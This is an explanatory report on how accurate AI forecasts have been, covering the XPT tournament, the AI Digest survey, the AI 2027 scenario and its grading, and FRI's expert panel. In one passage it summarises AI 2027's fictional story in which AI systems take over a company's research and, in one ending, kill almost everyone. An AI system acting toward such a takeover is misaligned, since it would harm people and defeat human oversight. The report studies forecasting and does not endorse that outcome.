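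Steinhardt compared Metaculus with the XPT more directly in 2023. The 2024 scores weren't known yet, so he used Metaculus forecasts from that August as a stand-in for the truth, because the site's users had nearly a year's more information than the XPT's participants. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be higher than a level the superforecasters had been 95% sure it would stay below. For the AI experts' equivalent level, the chance was 30%, still far more than 5%. Steinhardt therefore ranked the experts above the superforecasters but thought both groups' ranges were too narrow.

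Steinhardt had also entered his own predictions in July 2022, shortly after the MATH surprise. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was somewhat above the middle. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU for the second year in a row, although Steinhardt had said publicly that their estimate looked too low. These results cover only two questions, but they suggest that people who followed the field closely could forecast benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead, at least once they had seen how quickly scores could jump.

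### How much these results should count

The last column of the table gives a likelihood ratio for each question. It measures how much more strongly the experts had expected the result than the superforecasters had. If the four results were unrelated, the ratios could simply be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. Someone who initially thought the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely to be right would end up more than 98% confident in the experts' view.

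But the results are closely related. Developers made large language models bigger, trained them on more data and found better ways to get them to reason in steps, and these changes improved every result in the table.

At the other extreme, the four results could be so closely linked that AI reaches the Olympiad standard only if it has also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the Olympiad result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The overall ratio falls from 65 to 3.7, and someone who began with no preference would be about 79% confident in the experts' view. The right ratio is probably closer to 3.7 than to 65, but it should be somewhat above 3.7 because the Olympiad result also needed advances in mathematical reasoning that a good score on a reading test didn't guarantee.

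Even the individual percentages are less reliable than they look. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and each answered only some of the short-range questions, so the experts' figure for any one benchmark must come from a small number of people.

Some of those people may also have known things that the superforecasters couldn't. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post, an XPT participant wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Others who worked at AI companies or tested models for them may have answered with some idea of what was coming. If so, experts would still be worth listening to about next year's benchmarks, but we would learn little from their short-range forecasts about how well they can judge what AI will do decades from now, when nobody has inside information.

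Other evidence from 2022 is less favorable to AI experts. In the middle of that year, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do these things within months. Researchers in a 2016 survey were fairly well calibrated overall, but they expected too much progress in robotics and games and too little in language.

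Steinhardt suggests that the XPT's experts may have done better partly because experts who volunteer to make forecasts are more likely to be good at it, and because people think harder about a formal prediction with a little money attached than about a casual remark. He had based his low opinion of researchers' forecasts in 2022 mostly on such remarks, and he became more optimistic about experts after seeing the XPT's numbers.

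On at least one AI question, the experts moved away from a better answer during discussion. FRI asked how much the most expensive training run would cost, and both groups' final medians for 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million. A reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence looked up the earlier rounds and found that the experts had started much higher and come down after discussion, while the superforecasters had moved up only slightly. The blog predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The question doesn't close until 2030, but the leading AI companies have almost certainly spent more than $180 million on a single run already.

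### All 38 questions

The experts' lead on AI disappears across all 38 questions, which also covered renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was ahead of the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the better group would beat a randomly chosen member of the worse one only about 55% of the time.

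Both groups did far better than members of the public. FRI gave the questions to a sample of educated people, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. A tournament participant that far below the median would have been at about the 3rd percentile. Members of the public therefore have good reason to prefer either group's short-range forecasts to their own first guesses, but this result doesn't help them choose between the two groups.

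Climate technology shows why the overall scores came out level. Here both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' medians were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

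On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, which changed faster than either group expected, while the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, which changed more slowly. The climate results make the AI results harder to interpret. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps specialists in any new technology tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to advance quickly. The data fit both explanations, and both may be partly true.

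FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. For example, direct air capture plants were already removing roughly 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly perfect, while the experts' median was 60 times too high.

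The no-change rule would have been a poor guide to AI over the same period. Applied to the MATH benchmark in autumn 2022, it would have given a score of about 50% for 2024, but AI had reached nearly 70% by mid-2023. A rule can therefore beat most people over 38 questions and still fail on the few that matter most to someone worried about AI, and so can a person with an excellent general record.

FRI found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians also beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

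Medians work because people make different mistakes. If one forecaster puts the price of hydrogen much too high and another puts it much too low, the middle forecast is closer than either. But when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI and carbon capture, the median is wrong in that direction too. Discussion can make this worse by making people's errors more alike. Another reader of Planned Obsolescence, commenting on the forecasts of training costs, said the superforecasters they had met seemed to defer to one another a lot. The reader added that this would be sensible for people who have seen one another forecast well.

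### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

FRI had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared their median estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter's estimates didn't differ consistently from the least accurate quarter's. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

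So neither someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely nor someone who thinks it is fairly likely can say that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them, at least if "best" means most accurate on the questions that have closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes only that short-range accuracy has so far been limited evidence about whose views of long-range risk are most credible.

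The tournament could easily have missed a real connection between forecasting skill and estimates of these risks, however. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also weakens any correlation that exists. If the correlation between true skill and estimates of extinction risk were 0.3, and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the correlation in the data would be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

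The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, but luck must have mattered a lot. Each person answered only some of the 38 questions. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, and when such an event doesn't happen, almost everyone scores well, so the question does little to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. The questions that did separate people included several related ones on language models, where one lucky guess about the pace of progress would have raised a person's score on more than one question.

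The scores also combine very different subjects, and forecasting hydrogen prices well is little evidence that someone understands AI. FRI could score only the AI questions, but people who expect rapid AI progress may also be more worried about AI, so worried forecasters would look more accurate after a period of rapid progress. That would be some evidence for their view of how quickly AI improves, but not for the separate belief that very capable AI would kill people, which accounted for most of the disagreement between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

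Scores can distinguish between forecasters only if they made different predictions. Karger and colleagues found extreme forecasts among the participants most worried about AI only on long-range questions. Where worried and unworried participants gave similar forecasts for 2024, the results could not have favoured either side.

The next set of XPT questions closes in 2030, and FRI will then be able to check whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with forecasters' views on extinction. The questions cover AI's test scores and also its effects, such as the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. The two groups differed more than on any row of the first table when FRI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom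 does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome was likely.

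## AI-focused forecasters: the AI Digest survey and the AI 2027 scenario

AI-focused forecasters have built up a record since the XPT. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people, most with some experience in AI, answered the AI Digest survey about what AI would do in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a few colleagues have also published detailed scenarios of AI's future, most famously AI 2027, and have publicly revised their predicted dates ever since.

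### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to general readers, invited people to answer eleven questions about the end of 2025. It found respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. A sceptic would probably have picked this group as the most likely to overestimate AI.

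| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
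| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld covers simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

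The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups gave a better forecast than either had made.

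The SWE-bench forecast was also less accurate than it looks. The median forecast implied a rise of 16 points from o3's 71.7%, but the actual rise was 9. On Cybench, respondents expected a rise of 27 points, and the actual rise was 47. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

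Respondents had a good sense of how wrong they might be about benchmarks. For each quantity, between 111 and 149 of them also gave a usable 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. Five related questions from one year can't establish calibration, but the benchmark intervals were much better than the 2022 forecasts of MATH and MMLU, where the ranges were far too narrow.

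They did worse at predicting the risk ratings, from low to critical, that OpenAI gives its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and 65% that it would do the same for models acting autonomously. The median chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers was 30%. All three rises happened. The average Brier score of those medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

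Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they greatly underestimated. This was partly because the organisers' starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Figures from the end of that year would have given a starting point of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also overestimated how concerned Americans would be about AI.

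#### Timelines, rankings and superforecasters

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their mean scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance, given that individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

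This makes sense if people's timelines depend largely on what they think benchmarks mean. Epoch AI cites the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. An important disagreement between them is how much benchmark progress counts as progress toward AGI, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that.

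Some well-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. If the ranks were random, the chance of one named person finishing in the top three and another in the top 14 would be about 1 in 4,000. That overstates the evidence, because Epoch AI picked them as examples after seeing the rankings, and other well-known forecasters may have finished in the middle. Cotra came third even though she was, by her own account, too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she expected revenue of only about $17 billion.

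Comparing these results with the superforecasters' poor forecasts from 2022 doesn't show that AI-focused forecasters are better. The XPT's participants forecast two or more years ahead, mostly about different benchmarks, before ChatGPT. AI Digest's respondents looked only one year ahead, after AI had repeatedly beaten expectations, and many had just seen o3's results. Superforecasters might have done as well from the same starting point. FRI later asked both groups identical questions in its LEAP panel, which allows a fairer comparison.

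### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the exercise for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research and development. Final scores won't be available until the year is over, but Cotra published some forecasts of her own that can already be partly checked.

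Cotra's median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion. According to Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by December, but it had reached 94% by September. She also thought AI probably still couldn't write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October.

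Cotra, one of the best performers of 2025, slightly overestimated benchmark progress that year but was too cautious in 2026. At the start of 2026, she forecast the longest "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR would report by December. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The best figure was then just under five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, a little above what the trend since 2019 implied. About a month later, that already looked too low, and she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

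### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI development, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw arguments about whether language models really understood anything, elaborate systems that combined many calls to a model, and a wave of investment in apps that relied on the models and didn't quite work. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

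Not everything in the essay came true. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel.

One of the people who joined him was Lifland, who had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in the Hypermind contest. Alexander calls him a superforecaster and notes that he ranks first in the forecasting programme of RAND, a policy research organisation. He could reasonably count as either a superforecaster or an AI-focused forecaster in a comparison of the two groups.

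The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming early in 2027 and then speed up its research, leading to superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down in time to prevent this.

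The AI 2027 authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (their mode), but press coverage often treated it as their prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2027. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a more sceptical set of forecasts, Lifland said the scenario was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

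### How well the scenario has held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace. If the scenario has something happening nine months after publication and it takes twelve, the pace is 75%. In February 2026, the report put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

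The scenario's individual predictions erred in both directions. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, even though it depicted unusually fast progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's revenue by then at around $65 billion.

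AI 2027's story also contains mistakes. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the authors think the leading US companies were at most two months apart in late 2025. The Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority, but the authors have seen no sign of this. The biggest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which AI Digest's respondents also overestimated.

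#### Why a scenario is hard to score

A forecast of 30% can be given a Brier score once the outcome is known. A scenario gives no probabilities, and its authors don't expect all of it to happen. Even if a scenario had only ten details, each independent and 80% likely, all ten would come true just 11% of the time. One failed detail is therefore weak evidence that its authors forecast badly. But a sympathetic reader can use the same reasoning to excuse every failure.

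Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and then stretch or compress the remaining dates to fit. This makes some use of the details without requiring them all to be right. But the method has no fixed standard for "roughly on track", and the authors decide for themselves whether events qualify.

The estimated pace also depends on how they averaged the predictions. In the February grading, seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging within each category before combining the categories gave a pace of 58–66%, while treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower numbers, which were less favorable to their forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that in August they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The rise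 from 65% to 70–90% may therefore partly reflect the change in which predictions were graded.

A pace below 100% doesn't mean that the authors were too optimistic about AI, because the scenario was faster than Lifland, one of them, expected. When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, his median date for AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. His date was roughly 63 months away and the scenario's was 23, so his forecast implied a pace of about 37% if progress was steady. By the authors' own grading, progress has so far been closer to the scenario than to Lifland's median forecast. He could reply that some of the delays he allowed for would come later, when the remaining problems got harder.

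#### The leap in 2027

A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 contains two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it then quickly takes over most office work. Getting the first story right would be little evidence that the second will happen. The reader argued that jobs are full of tedious work that AI shows no sign of handling, and that AI 2027 treats AI improving itself as a switch that solves everything.

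For most of the 2025 predictions, the objection is sound. SWE-bench scores and clumsy shopping assistants would have looked much the same whether or not a leap was coming. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research, which AI 2027 calls uplift, does bear on the leap. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and pointed out that the authors' own grading put its progress at only 17% of the scenario's pace.

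Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they now think they overestimated how useful AI was to researchers in early 2025, and that uplift has since grown about as fast as they expected from that lower base. This is a reasonable defence, but misjudging the present is still a mistake, and they can only estimate uplift because nobody can observe it directly.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. If so, the prediction graded worst in February is now ahead of schedule. But the estimate covers only Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere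 from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' median dates for AGI over time.

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

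Lifland based his 2021 forecast partly on a rule of thumb that people in AI are biased toward early dates. He changed his date to 2050 in July 2022, after seeing the Hypermind contest's first results. In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, both authors moved their dates later.

They then reversed direction. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough at coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, although they were using the same model and much the same evidence.

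After METR's report in November, all the forecasters behind the update thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. With AI this capable, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

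Revising a forecast in both directions is not a bad sign, because forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it. The size of the November revision is more worrying. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies. The group had said in August that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive gave similar answers. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the same people choose the inputs for all the methods, as the group acknowledged at the time.

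If METR's estimate holds up, the authors were mistaken in 2025 to move their dates later; otherwise, the November update is an overreaction to one report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

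### The timelines model and its critics

AI 2027 came with a mathematical model for estimating when AI would automate coding. In mid-2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, found several problems with the model. An important dispute was over its assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system can do one-hour tasks, the next doubling takes five months, and the goal is tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings away, which would take 55 months at a constant rate but about 34 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Acceleration also makes the starting point matter much less. A system that could do only one-minute tasks would need 17 doublings, which would take 85 months at the constant rate but only 42 at the accelerating one. Even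 an infinite time horizon is just 50 months away at the accelerating rate, so a forecaster who assumes such acceleration will get an early date almost regardless of what today's systems can do.

In response to criticism, the authors agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The mistake in the graph still affects how accurate the scenario looks, because time horizons have grown at 66% of the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run that matches the scenario's dates. The authors also admitted that the maximum score they had assumed for RE-Bench was a guess, but thought that fitting a curve with a guessed maximum was better than fitting none.

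Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In December, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's report later suggested they had underestimated this speedup. The authors still regard the shape of the time-horizon trend as a serious weakness, because people disagree strongly about it and it can change the forecast enormously. By August 2026 they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

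### Choosing forecasters after the fact

People now cite Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true. But many people have written about the future of AI, and readers mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right. If 1,000 people each publish a five-year forecast, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of looking prescient by luck, about five of them will. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the essay's accuracy, since it makes many specific claims rather than one bold one. But nobody has a list of comparable essays from 2021 to show how unusual it was.

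Whether people seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI can depend on which predictions you collect. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public statements, finds that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. For example, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Todd looked mainly at surveys and his own forecasts, and concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. Both can be right, because people who expect little progress seldom say so publicly, but surveys include their answers too.

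Grading forecasts as right or wrong also loses information. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher in the collection, gave a 60% chance that in 2025 a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. None did, so the collection marks his forecast false. But Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, someone who had dismissed the idea as absurd would have got a better grade for 2025 despite having a worse picture of where AI was heading.

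The Good Judgment Project dealt with this problem by picking its superforecasters at the end of one season and testing them in the next. Kokotajlo has had a similar test. He was already well known for the 2021 essay when AI 2027 came out, so nobody picked out the scenario after seeing how it turned out, which makes its record better evidence of his skill than the essay is. The November forecast will test him and his colleagues again by the end of 2027.

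Someone's complete list of predictions gives a more realistic picture of their accuracy than their best-known successes do. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investor, ends each year with about ten predictions. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Even the full hit rate of 48% is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

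## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026: capability forecasts against results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, FRI sends the same five or six questions to large groups of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer them in the same few weeks. By June 2026 it had completed nine of these rounds, which it calls waves, on subjects from robotics to the dangers covered in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

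### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. FRI wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it started from lists such as the most-cited AI authors and contributors to the largest models. Good Judgment supplied 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also took part, most of whom had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies.

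Many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, and LEAP has a milder version of the same problem. About 28% of respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the experts FRI invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI's main results barely changed when it reweighted the answers to match the invited group, but reweighting can't correct for differences FRI didn't measure, such as how interesting people find AI forecasting.

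Panelists get a flat fee per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or about eight minutes per question, including the written explanation. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, although FRI paid superforecasters half as much. LEAP's forecasts are therefore informed but quick judgments, whereas the XPT's participants had months to think and argue.

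For most quantities, each panelist gives a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the result will be lower, and a high one with a 25% chance that it will be higher. FRI usually reports the median of the middle estimates, which hides a lot of disagreement. About half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

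In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and industry employees gave similar answers, although people often assume that those who work at AI companies are the most bullish. Superforecasters expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. But superforecasters expected more than the experts did from AI-discovered drugs, forecasting that they would make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. It is too early to score either forecast.

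### Mathematics, programming and long tasks

AI has already matched or passed several of the panel's capability forecasts. The table shows each group's median forecast and the best result so far.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
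| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | well under 23% | well under 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

#### FrontierMath

When panelists made their FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025, FRI told them that the best score was 19%. The end-of-year result, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, exceeded more than three-quarters of the experts' middle estimates. The miss was not shocking, though, because the typical expert's high estimate was 41.3%, which meant giving a score of about 40% or more roughly one chance in four.

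The longer-range forecasts did much worse. For 2030, the typical expert's high estimate was 93%, and AI passed it more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to reach 90% by then. The public's median for 2030 was 25 points below the experts', and AI had come within 10 points of it by the end of 2025.

AI Digest's respondents had done better on the same benchmark, with a median of 40%, although they answered at least several months earlier. A higher starting point may have helped them, since many of them knew about o3's 24%. FRI's 19% came from Epoch AI's own tests, and one panelist suspected that existing models could get well over 30% with much more computing power for each problem.

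Murphy and colleagues summarise the panel's explanations. Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the MATH benchmark, where scores had risen from 7% to 90% in about three years. Some with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they replicate linguistic patterns, while advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity.

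#### LiveCodeBench Pro

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. By either figure, AI reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

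The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the hard section then had only 15 problems and that the best models had each solved one. A score of 14% is therefore about two problems, 33% is five, and 53% is eight. The median expert expected AI to solve roughly one more problem in a year. With so few problems, a single good model can change the score a lot, so the experts clearly underestimated progress in this case, but the result doesn't measure precisely by how much.

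#### METR's time horizon

The METR question used a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

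#### Scoring forecasts early

Only the first row of the table has reached its deadline, and scoring the others now introduces a bias. A forecast for December 2026 can be shown to be too low at any time, because a record score never goes back down, but it can't be shown to be too high until December is over. An early scorecard will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final one, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. This bias doesn't explain the size of the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but it means the table isn't a fair sample of all LEAP's capability questions.

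The table also gives little reason to rank superforecasters below experts. The two groups gave similar forecasts on FrontierMath, and the superforecasters were slightly more accurate on METR's time horizon. In the XPT, by contrast, the experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did.

### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by August 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. In FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Todd, also a LEAP panelist, gave it a 7% chance by the end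 of 2027.

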